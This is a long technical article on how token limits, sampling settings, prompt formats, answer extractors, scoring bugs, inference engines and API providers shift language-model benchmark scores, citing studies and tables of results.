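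The plateau at 1,024 tokens applies to one small model on short problems. Reasoning models can write many thousands of tokens on a hard question, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens for all current Claude models. Tokenizers also differ, so the same limit may allow less text from one model than from another. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than the older one. A limit of 1,024 tokens therefore holds as much text as about 790 tokens did before, and a limit that was just long enough for an older Claude model's answers could cut off a newer model's.

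Verma therefore recommends choosing the limit separately for each model, task and reasoning mode. The evaluator raises it on a separate set of questions until hardly any answers are truncated and the score stops rising. The published result should include the limit, the truncation rate, the stopping conditions, and typical and high-end answer lengths.

### Answers that end early for other reasons

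Harnesses usually compute the truncation rate from the stop reason the service returns with each answer. That reason can be misleading, so a low truncation rate doesn't prove that the answers are complete.

In version 0.4.0 of lm-evaluation-harness, a bug in the handling of stop sequences sometimes cut off the output of Hugging Face models too early. EleutherAI fixed it in 0.4.1, according to its *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes*, but papers that used 0.4.0 still report scores from that version. Counting the answers that reached the token limit would not have revealed the problem, because the bug did not involve that limit. Such cases are hard to spot in OpenAI's format, which returns the same reason, "stop", whether the model finished or wrote a stop sequence. Claude's format has a separate value for stop sequences and also returns the string that matched, according to AWS's *Request and Response*.

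A more recent defect, fixed in Inspect 0.3.287 (October 31, 2026), could cut off long Gemini answers at the output cap for a single request. Short multiple-choice answers would never have reached this cap, so a rerun on the new version might change Gemini's score on long tasks but not its other scores.

The service may sometimes return the wrong stop reason. In the forum thread *Truncated Response Issue with Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview*, a developer with a limit of 24,000 tokens described responses that broke off in the middle of structured data. One run had used about 11,000 tokens for reasoning and output, and the service reported a normal ending. This is a user's report about a 2025 preview model, and the cause could have been elsewhere. But it suggests a second check that doesn't depend on the service: counting the responses in which the extractor finds no answer and reading a few of them.

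### What leading models still accept

Whether a current model accepts a temperature depends on its developer and, at OpenAI, on whether the model is reasoning.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature and top-p from a request unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that level, so they never accept either setting. Evaluators can set temperature to 0 on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only with reasoning turned off.

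Anthropic removed sampling settings in steps. It told developers migrating to Claude 4.5 models that they could set temperature or top-p, but not both. Since Claude Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic, any non-default value for temperature, top-p or top-k has returned an error. OpenRouter ignores these settings instead, so a request for temperature 0 that fails at Anthropic can succeed through OpenRouter.

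Inspect's documentation lists support for seeds, top-k, and the frequency and presence penalties for Google, but doesn't distinguish between Gemini models. Moonshot AI fixes the temperature for Kimi K2.6, and also fixes top-p at 0.95 and both penalties at 0.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Seed | Control over reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Deprecated, best effort | Effort, from low upward |
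| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only without reasoning | Deprecated, best effort | Effort, including none |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Defaults only | Not on Inspect's list | Effort |
| Gemini, through Inspect | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fixed | Not on Inspect's list | Reasoning on or off |
| An open model on vLLM | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model |

Reasoning effort is the main remaining control, but it doesn't replace temperature because it changes how much work the model does without removing the randomness. An evaluator who can't use greedy decoding has to run each question several times and report the average with its uncertainty.

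Default effort levels also differ between models. Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a user who compares them without setting effort is comparing different levels as well as different models. OpenAI advises users moving from GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-6.1 Terra to test both at the same effort. That makes sense for two generations from one developer, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't define "medium" by a common standard.

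### The same settings for every model, or each developer's own

Evaluators disagree about whether to give every model identical settings or to use the ones each developer recommends. The two approaches measure different things.

Identical settings show how models behave under one fixed procedure and prevent the evaluator from tuning one model while neglecting another. They are the right choice for comparing two versions of the same model, such as the original and a compressed copy, because any difference in results beyond noise must come from the change between versions.

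The same temperature can affect unrelated models differently. Suppose model A's best token typically leads the next one by 4 logits, and model B's by 1. At temperature 1, A is 55 times as likely to choose its best token as the next one, while B is only 2.7 times as likely, so B strays from its best token much more often. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removes that difference, but it can make some reasoning models loop. Imagine that at temperature 0, A scores 71% and B 68%, and that B loops on 8% of the questions until it reaches the token limit. With each developer's recommended settings, A scores 72% and B 75%. Both rankings are correct for the settings used, and B's truncation rate at temperature 0 would explain the reversal.

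Testing each model at its developer's recommended settings shows what a customer gets by following the developer's instructions, which is usually what people want to know when they choose a model. But developers have an interest in the result. They can recommend whichever settings score best on well-known benchmarks, or publish scores at maximum effort when most customers use the default. Recommended settings can also give one model far more tokens than another, so the comparison should include how many tokens each model used.

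GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 do not let users choose a temperature, so an evaluation cannot set the same one for all three. Leaving temperature unset for every model applies each developer's defaults, which are not necessarily uniform. Comparisons between developers should therefore use recommended sampling settings and publish them.

The right token limit depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A generous limit for each model shows what it can do when it has room to finish. A common limit, such as 4,096 tokens, shows what each model can do on a fixed budget, so truncated answers count as failures by design. That is reasonable if cost or speed matters, but a common limit inherited from an old benchmark measures neither what a model can do with room to finish nor what it can do on a relevant budget. The same limit also allows different amounts of text for models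 with different tokenizers.

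## How prompt format, scoring method and answer extraction change the score

In 2023, people noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation code. The leaderboard used lm-evaluation-harness, whereas Meta had adapted the original script from MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley. Hugging Face ran both on the same models, along with HELM's version of the benchmark, and the three implementations did not all rank the same model first. Two of the three compared probabilities instead of generating an answer, so temperature and token limits can't explain the differences.

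### One question under three implementations

One MMLU question asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct answer, A, is that it damaged support for the American economic model, and D is that the world used the dollar less. The original MMLU implementation, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness all put five solved examples before the question and end the prompt with "Answer:". Only the original and HELM open with a line that names the subject. HELM and lm-evaluation-harness add "Question:" before the question, and only lm-evaluation-harness adds "Choices:" before the options.

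The scoring differed more than the prompts. Suppose the correct answer is A, and after "Answer:" a model gives "The" a probability of 0.4, A 0.3, B 0.15, C 0.1 and D 0.05. The original script compares only the four letters, so the model gets the point. HELM scores the token the model would generate, which is "The", and gives no point.

The January 2023 version of lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the whole options, letter and text together. Each extra token lowers an option's total log-probability, so length affects the result. If option A has 14 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.69, its total is −9.7. If D has 10 tokens with an average of −0.92, its total is −9.2, so D wins and the model gets no point. If each total were divided by the number of tokens, A would win.

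| Model | Original | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon 40B is third in two columns and first in the last one. The original and HELM columns mostly agree, presumably because five examples are enough to make these models answer with a letter. No fixed correction would convert one column into another, since whole-option scoring lowered LLaMA 65B's score by about 15 points and raised GPT-NeoX's by 7.

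Hugging Face considered choosing whichever implementation gave the highest average, to show as much of each model's ability as possible. The objection is that comparing only the four letters reveals the form of the answer, which may help weak models too much. The lm-evaluation-harness developers eventually changed its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face started recalculating the leaderboard.

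### Three extractors on the same answers

The 2023 comparison changed the prompt and the scoring together. Verma isolated the effect of answer extraction by saving one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K and scoring it with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave 90.37%. Taking the number after "####", the marker that GSM8K's own solutions use, gave 87.87%. A looser rule gave 54.59%. It looked for phrases such as "the answer is" or for a closing equation, and took the last number only if it found neither.

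The marker rule scored 33 fewer answers as correct than the last-number rule, because some answers did not put their final value right after the marker. The looser rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working. The last-number rule is still not safe in general, because if a model writes "She earns $18, which is 20% more than yesterday", it extracts 20 instead of 18.

In Verma's experiment on token limits, the same model scored 92.04% on the same questions, also with a limit of 512 tokens. That is higher than all three results here, so something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt. It's a small example of how hard it is to keep a set-up fixed, even for one person working with one model.

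Verma recommends using a checker that treats 18 and 18.0 as equal and testing it against human-labeled answers, but didn't measure how well such a checker works.

### Why letter probabilities fail behind a chat template

Verma also scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

| Prompt | Solved examples | Scoring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | 0 | Generate an answer, extract the letter | 77.20% |
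| Chat template | 5 | Generate an answer, extract the letter | 75.20% |
| Raw text | 5 | Log-likelihood of the options | 75.80% |
| Chat template | Not stated | Probability of each letter as the first token | 21.10% |

The top three scores are within 2 points of each other. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so some or all of that difference could be chance. The last score is below the 25% that random guessing would give, and is about what a model might get by choosing the same letter every time.

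The problem is that the harness compares the probabilities of the answer letters only at the first token of the response. In a raw prompt, each of the five examples has a letter after "Answer:", so the next token is likely to be a letter. A chat template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and a chat model is likely to start with "The" or with some reasoning. If "The" has a probability of 0.98, B might have 0.0004 and C 0.0003. The harness then records B, even if the model would have gone on to write "The correct answer is C".

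Two 2024 papers had already described this mismatch. *My Answer is C* found that first-token probabilities match chat models' written answers poorly and are more sensitive to the prompt's format. In *Look at the Text*, Gemma 7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by its first token and 50.8% by its written answer, but Mistral 7B scored 53.2% and 53.6%. Verma's results also vary by model, with a gap between the two methods of 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B. Verma suggests several possible reasons, such as how each tokenizer splits the letters, but didn't test them.

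A scoring method that works for one model may not work for another, and it may behave differently in the next version of a harness. In version 0.4.6, for example, EleutherAI changed how lm-evaluation-harness handles delimiters under chat templates and listed the change as incompatible with earlier versions.

According to the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, the standard method for models with chat or reasoning training since about 2024 has been to have the model generate an answer and then extract it. Log-likelihood scoring remains standard during pretraining, when a model often can't answer in a clean format. As a result, a base model's score and its chat version's score often come from different methods.

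Even the order of the solved examples can change the score. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its MMLU score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. The lowest score came from the order in which the examples appear in the source, which many people would use by default. The model may have stopped answering in a form that the scoring could read, since the drop seems too large to come from lost knowledge of the subjects, but the published scores don't show whether this happened.

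All these figures come from one author, who tested models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and did not release the code or the lists of questions. Testing five orders on one model also can't show how large the effect usually is. The experiments show that such gaps can occur, but are poor evidence of how common the gaps are.

### How much the choice matters for newer models

Epoch AI found much smaller effects when it compared four implementations of GPQA-Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA. They all use the same questions but different prompts:

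- lm-evaluation-harness asks the model to think step by step and sets the temperature to 0 for models behind a network interface.
- OpenAI's simple-evals also asks for step-by-step thinking, requires a last line with "Answer:" and a letter, and uses a temperature of 0.5.
- openbench, from the chip company Groq, has the same last line and temperature but doesn't mention thinking.
- The code that OpenAI released with gpt-oss only asks for a final letter and uses a temperature of 1.

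Epoch AI ran gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so the standard error of a single run is about 3 points. Epoch AI saw a similar spread when it repeated the same implementation, and it didn't find the differences significant. An effect as large as Verma's 56 points is therefore very unlikely for this model and benchmark, but Epoch AI could easily have missed a real difference of 2 or 3 points.

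Newer models are probably less sensitive because they follow format instructions more reliably. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used a language model to extract the answers, with text patterns as a fallback, and found a valid answer in 101,977 of 102,048 responses. It excluded the other 71 from the scores, which hardly affects the results.

Simpler rules also work for most models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, *ABCD* (2026) found that a pattern based on "answer is" matched over 95% of most models' outputs, but only about 70 to 80% for two DeepSeek models. When the pattern doesn't match, the score depends on the fallback rule. The official MMLU-Pro code can fall back on the last standalone capital letter from A to J, so a closing "I am confident in this" would count as option I.

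In the broadest recent test, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One of the benchmarks, RedSage-Bench, comes with three rules for scoring the same generated answers, and its creators didn't say which is official.

| Model | Whole answer must match | Start of answer must match | Letter extracted by pattern |
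|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5% | 91.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 86.6% | 86.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.1% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

The choice of rule changes GPT-5.4's score by half a point and Llama 3.3's by more than 24 points. The median gap in the audit was 1.3 points, and the largest was 79.7, for a small model specialized in cybersecurity. The rule usually makes little difference, but it can greatly change a particular open model's score, and an average over many models won't show which one.

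Generated answers aren't always the better measure, either. On the same benchmark, Gemma 4 scored 45.7% from generated answers and 86.6% by log-likelihood, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. Qwen3.6 therefore leads by 40 points on generated answers but trails by 27 on log-likelihood. Someone who ran only one method would have no reason to doubt the result, since 46% or 59% is a plausible score for a mediocre model.

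Some of the failures came from the prompt. CyberMetric, another of the eight benchmarks, ends its prompt by asking for the answer in the format "ANSWER: X". Gemma 4 copied the X instead of replacing it with a letter on 404 of 500 questions and scored 4.0%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored at least 96% with the same prompt. No extractor could have recovered an answer from those 404 responses, because they didn't contain a choice.

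A harness that leaves unreadable answers out of the average can report a high score even when most answers are unreadable. One CTI-Bench task, which tests whether models can identify the root cause of a software vulnerability, is scored this way. Gemma 4 produced two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct, so its official score was 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. With a repaired prompt and extractor, it scored 70.9%.

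These are the most extreme cases from benchmarks whose code had obvious faults, and Berriche and colleagues don't claim that the rates carry over to other fields, but the cases are consistent with the other evidence. Verma had to discard some results for gpt-oss-20b because the parser didn't match the model's output format. RedSage-Bench's rules also did badly on that model, although Epoch AI got sensible scores from gpt-oss with several prompts. For a leading closed model on an ordinary multiple-choice benchmark, the prompt and the extractor are unlikely to change the score by more than a few points. For an open model with an unusual output format, a base model or a small specialized model, evaluators should read some of the answers before they trust the score.

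A few points can also change a ranking when the best models have similar scores. Berriche and colleagues reran all eight benchmarks with one standardized harness, and nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose five places on one benchmark and fell five on another.

### When the same extractor favors one of two models

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows why using one extractor for every model may not make a comparison fair. Reinforcement learning on math problems with program-checked final answers often also raises a model's scores in other subjects, and researchers have taken this as a sign that the training transfers. But math models usually write their final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it, and many extractors check there first.

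Lyu took 500 science questions from ARC and compared Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with a version that had gone through this training. On one question, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes gave the point to the trained model alone. Over all 500 questions, that extractor reported a gain of 30.6 points from training. Lyu's own extractor, which reads stated answers in either form, found a gain of 9.8. Lyu calls the difference the format gain, and its share of the reported gain is

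$$\frac{30.6 - 9.8}{30.6} = 68\%$$

With two other extractors from public code, the same answers showed a gain of 1.0 and a loss of 1.8, respectively. Even the gain of 9.8 is probably too high, because Lyu's extractor missed 43 correct base-model answers that another extractor parsed.

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the format gain made up 82% of the reported gain. To check this, Lyu had other language models read a sample of the answers without seeing the correct option, and told them not to solve the questions themselves. Based on their readings, the share was 77%.

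If the prompt asks for a boxed answer, it is reasonable to count using the box as a real ability and give the trained models credit for it. But learning to use a box isn't evidence that math training improved a model's knowledge of science. Lyu tried prompts with and without a request for a box, and the share was 79% with it and 86% without it.

The 82% doesn't apply to the gains in published papers, because Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' developers don't use them for. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, the share was about 2%, with a confidence interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. That base model already boxed its answers when asked, so it had little to gain from better formatting. The share depends on whether the two models put their answers in different places. Evaluators can check this by counting how often the extractor finds an answer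 for each model, and by scoring the same answers with a second extractor.

### Defects in the scoring code

So far, the extractors have done what their developers intended. Scoring code can also have bugs, and the UK AI Security Institute fixed several in Inspect in September and October 2026:

| Version | Date | Defect | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3.262 | September 2 | A garbled verdict from a judge model, such as "GRADE: CI", counted as correct | Too high |
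| 0.3.264 | September 16 | Letters in bold or in LaTeX math notation counted as wrong | Too low |
| 0.3.270 | September 25 | The F1 scorer ignored repeated words | Either way |
| 0.3.277 | October 6 | Any answer got full marks if the reference was empty after clean-up | Too high |
| 0.3.287 | October 31 | Blank options shifted the letters of the options after them | Either way |

The defect with bold letters puts models that bold their answers at a disadvantage. If two models each choose the right option on 430 of 500 questions, but one of them puts its letter in bold on 30 of those, the old version reports 80% for that model and 86% for the other.

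F1 measures how well the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference. With precision $P$, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference is "New York New York" and the model answers "New York", ignoring repeated words gives an F1 of 1. Counting them gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/4, so F1 falls to 0.67. If the reference is "bye bye love" and the model answers "bye bye baby", counting repeated words raises F1 from 0.5 to 0.67.

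The empty-reference defect could affect a question whose reference is only punctuation, because the scorer strips punctuation before comparing the two texts. Every model would have received the point, which would have raised all the scores and made the models look slightly more alike.

In version 0.4.2 of lm-evaluation-harness, EleutherAI changed how the harness extracts answers to MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in several languages, and the score on the English problems in the developers' example rose from 0 to 50%. A similar change raised the score of Microsoft's Orca 2 model on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 0 to 42%.

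If the evaluator has saved the model's answers, they can fix an extractor or scorer without running the model again. Inspect has a command that re-scores a finished log, so it is easy to measure how the bold-letter fix changes an old result. Fixing a faulty prompt takes more compute because the model has to answer every question again, and the new answers may differ for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

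## The same weights on different inference engines and providers

An evaluator who has fixed the prompt, settings and extractor must still choose an inference engine or provider to run an open model, whose weights anyone can download. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 121 engines that users run themselves, 51 hosted platforms and 28 routers. They also measured how much the choice of engine changes a score.

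### Five engines and a reference

Pape and colleagues ran five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, and used Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. The benchmarks were GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The researchers kept everything else as constant as possible, using 16-bit precision, one type of GPU, greedy decoding and one question at a time. Their own code applied the chat template so that no engine could use its own version. They repeated every run with twelve seeds.

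The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest of the six average scores.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond | SimpleQA Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

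Six of the 20 gaps are below one point, and the median is 3.3. On GSM8K the engine hardly mattered for the three Qwen3 models, but DeepSeek's small reasoning model scored 78.47% on the reference and 61.87% on Ollama, a gap of 16.60 points. The SimpleQA gaps look small partly because the scores are low. Llama's scores, for example, ranged from 1.81 to 2.64.

Repeating the run on one engine would not have exposed the problem, because in most cases all twelve seeds gave the same score. Someone who tested the DeepSeek model only on Ollama would have seen 61.87% twelve times and probably trusted it.

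Individual answers also changed more than the average scores did. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model's final answer on Ollama differed from the reference on 361 of 1,319 questions (27.37%), but its score fell by the equivalent of only 219 questions. The other changes canceled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

Rankings were more stable than scores. Pape and colleagues ranked the models on each of the four benchmarks with each of the five engines, and 19 of the 20 rankings matched the reference. The exception was GPQA-Diamond on LMDeploy. Of the benchmark's 198 questions, Qwen3 4B answered five more correctly than the DeepSeek model on the reference (35.86% to 33.33%) but one fewer on LMDeploy (35.35% to 35.86%).

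### How much the defaults explain

The largest effects came from engines that made changes to the prompt or settings that the user had not requested. Many models expect a special token at the beginning of a text, which the chat template normally adds. Ollama also added one to the start of the prompt, even in raw mode, and LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1.

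For the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, turning off the penalty raised Ollama's score from 61.87% to 73.54%, a gain of 11.67 points that closes 70% of the gap to the reference. Removing the extra token while leaving the penalty on raised the score to 69.22%, a gain of 7.35 points. Pape and colleagues tested the two changes separately, and either one probably corrects many of the same answers. The combined gain is therefore probably smaller than the sum of the two, which would put Ollama at 80.89%, higher than any engine in the experiment.

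LMDeploy's scores give a better estimate of the two defaults' combined effect. LMDeploy also added the token for this model and scored 73.54%, the same as Ollama without its penalty. Removing the token raised LMDeploy's score to 78.24%. If removing it had the same effect on Ollama, correcting both defaults would raise Ollama's score to about 78.2%, and the defaults would account for about 16.4 of the 16.6 points in the largest gap. This extrapolation suggests that almost none of that gap comes from the arithmetic inside the engines.

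The same defaults affected Llama 3.1 differently. Removing the token raised its GSM8K score by 8.34 points, while turning off the penalty raised it by only 1.67. Qwen3 4B's template doesn't use the token, and turning off the penalty didn't change its average score. An evaluator therefore can't correct a published Ollama score by adding a fixed number of points.

### Numerical drift

Even with the defaults corrected, engines round and order their calculations differently, which occasionally changes the most probable token. Pape and colleagues switched off individual optimizations and found that this did not consistently raise or lower scores. On Ollama, disabling the prefix cache, which stores intermediate computations for the shared beginning of prompts, raised the DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points on GPQA-Diamond and lowered it by 0.47 on GSM8K. Disabling CUDA graphs, which let a GPU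 replay a recorded sequence of operations, raised Llama's GPQA-Diamond score by 1.52 points on SGLang and lowered the DeepSeek model's by 1.52 on vLLM.

The one reversal in the rankings depended on one such detail, how the engine breaks ties. At 16-bit precision, two tokens can tie for the highest logit. The reference then selects the one with the lower token ID, while LMDeploy's result depended on which parallel computation finished first. When Pape and colleagues patched LMDeploy to use the same rule as the reference, the DeepSeek model fell to 32.32% and Qwen3 4B to 34.85%, which put Qwen3 4B ahead again.

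Transformers had the best average rank but was the sole winner in only 7 of the 20 combinations, and vLLM takes first place if GSM8K is left out. Requiring everyone to use Transformers, the reference engine, would also slow evaluation, since Qwen3 30B produced about 12 tokens per second on it and 137 on SGLang. Because no engine is best everywhere, someone who tries several and publishes the highest score can gain a few points without improving the model, so Pape and colleagues recommend choosing the engine before seeing any results.

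The differences persisted at a temperature of 0.7 and on another type of GPU, where the largest gap was 17.21 points. However, the models tested were fairly small, and the engines processed one request at a time in the main experiment. Using a batch size of four also changed the scores slightly.

### How often papers name the engine

To find out whether readers could check for such effects, Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers published from 2023 to 2025 at five leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A language model identified 9,018 that ran open text models locally. Of the 2,257 that gave no link to code, only 820 (36%) named the engine.

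A paper's repository does not always show which software versions the experiments used. Among 6,098 papers with a GitHub repository, 460 had one that was deleted, empty or without source code, and another 1,778 had code but no list of the software it depends on. The remaining 3,860 (63%) had such a list, but a list can name vLLM without giving its version.

The survey probably somewhat overstates how often papers name their engine. The language model was instructed to treat open models behind a provider's interface as relevant, and to count providers and routers as engines. A paper that named only Together AI, a company that hosts open models, could therefore count as having named its engine. The researchers checked samples by hand, but the figures are still estimates from an automated reading.

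### Open models from different providers

An evaluator who runs a model through a provider doesn't control the inference engine, and the provider can introduce several other problems that lower scores. Epoch AI tested this with open models from late 2025: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. It ran GPQA-Diamond four times for each provider and averaged the scores. The averages differed between providers for every model, though by varying amounts.

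Some of the causes had little to do with the quality of the answers. Several providers of GLM-4.6 rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or incomplete replies before reaching the token limit. SiliconFlow, Friendli and Cerebras cut responses off below their advertised limits, even when requests allowed longer responses. gpt-oss-120b needs over 32,000 tokens for some of these questions, so Epoch AI had to drop providers whose limits were too low for that model. The test also revealed that OpenRouter had failed to pass the reasoning-effort setting correctly to Amazon.

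Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then scored them as wrong, which it doesn't normally do for its published benchmarks. This makes sense for comparing services, but it mixes reliability with accuracy. If a provider answers 90% of the questions and gets 80% of those right, its score is 72%, and a reader can't tell from that score whether requests failed or the provider's copy of the model is worse.

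Providers were also noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than the more established Qwen3. Epoch AI sees the same pattern in other releases, where bugs appear at launch and developers fix them over time. Launch is also when people most want independent scores. Evaluators can use the developer's own service as a reference, but those with private questions may not want to send them there, because its data security guarantees are often weaker.

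### What a router adds

A router can change providers in the middle of a run. By default, OpenRouter spreads requests for one model over several providers, and *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking an economics exam, found that those providers have different output limits. Suppose 20% of a model's answers need more than 16,000 tokens, and the router sends 30% of requests to a provider that cuts answers off at that length. About 6% of the answers are then truncated. If the router sends half of the requests there next week, the share rises to about 10%, even though the model name and settings haven't changed.

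Users can override the default by listing the providers to allow or exclude. A list of allowed providers is safer because, as *Wrong and More Confident* points out, if a name on the exclusion list no longer matches any provider, the request still succeeds, possibly through the provider the user wanted to avoid.

Fixing the provider isn't always enough, though. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight open models label the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence at temperature 0, through OpenRouter and 33 providers. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of the sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation was within providers rather than between them. The same task was perfectly reproducible on the researchers' own hardware.

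The 26% figure may be less of a problem for a benchmark score than it sounds, because a hundred identical labels is a strict requirement. If each call had an independent 1% chance of an unusual label, only 37% of the sentences would meet it. An average over many questions could still be stable, but the variation is a bigger problem for anyone who needs the same verdict on each question.

Other evidence suggests that two routes can differ by much more than 1%. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of models as judges, sent identical prompts to gpt-oss-120b through two routes with greedy decoding. The verdicts matched in 217 of 279 cases, or 78%. This comparison covers only one model and one pair of routes, so it doesn't give a typical rate of disagreement.

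### Testing a provider against a reference

Moonshot AI built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* after users complained about Kimi K2's tool calls on other services. The test sends a provider 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It uses an F1 score to measure how closely the model's decisions about when to call a tool match those on Moonshot's service, which serve as the reference. It also measures the share of tool calls that fit the tool's definition.

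Because sampling is random, even Moonshot's service doesn't fully agree with itself. For Kimi K2 0905, repeated runs gave an average F1 of 84% and a minimum of 82.71%, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. These are some of the results from November 2025:

| Service or engine | Tool calls | Valid calls | Agreement with Moonshot (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
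| vLLM, self-hosted | 1,325 | 76.00% | At least 80% |
| Together AI | 1,266 | 71.96% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.47% | 50.60% |

Groq's calls were all valid, but the model used tools too rarely. On Together AI it used tools often enough but made some invalid calls, so either measure alone would have missed one provider's problem. EvalScope's *k2 verifier* runs a version of the test, with half of the requests, inside an evaluation harness.

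Moonshot released a broader test with Kimi K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd scores that users reported came from wrong sampling settings, so the test first checks that the service enforces the right ones. It then runs benchmarks for images, tool calls, programming and long answers. The long answers, to mathematics competition problems, are meant to expose memory bugs and losses from reduced precision that short answers may not reveal. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

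Moonshot competes with the providers it tests and uses its own service as the reference. Artificial Analysis (2026) avoids that conflict of interest by running the official weights on its own machines. Its Endpoint Accuracy Index, launched in August 2026, tests tool calls, difficult academic questions and recall from long documents. It divides a provider's score on each test by the reference score and averages the three ratios. On gpt-oss-120b, some providers scored 22% on tool calls, compared with 37% for the reference. A provider with that result that matched the reference on the other two tests would still get an index of 86%, so the separate scores are more useful to someone who needs tool calls.

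The most restrictive providers of GLM-5.2 reached half the reference score or less on the academic questions because their output limits cut off the reasoning. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most providers were statistically indistinguishable from the reference. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* comparison puts 11 providers between 95% and 101%, with Nebius at 100% and Together AI at 101%. The model and the test differ from those of November 2025, so this comparison doesn't measure how much either company improved, but it does show that an old result is a poor guide to a provider's current performance. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes the results as dated snapshots for this reason.

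### What a model's name identifies

The model name in a paper may refer to the weights alone, a served model or an alias, though papers usually treat the score as a property of the named model. A served model is the weights plus the engine and its settings, the numerical precision, the chat template, the code that parses tool calls and the length limits. An alias is the name a user writes in a request, and the service determines which served model handles it. A router can send each request for the same alias to a different provider.

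In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran Moonshot's 4,000 requests on vLLM with the published Kimi K2 0905 weights and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's own service. Most of the failures came from errors in the prompt. vLLM left out a setting that the chat template needed, so the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also turned empty messages into lists, which the template then printed into the prompt. After the Kimi team updated the template, the same weights produced 1,007 valid calls.

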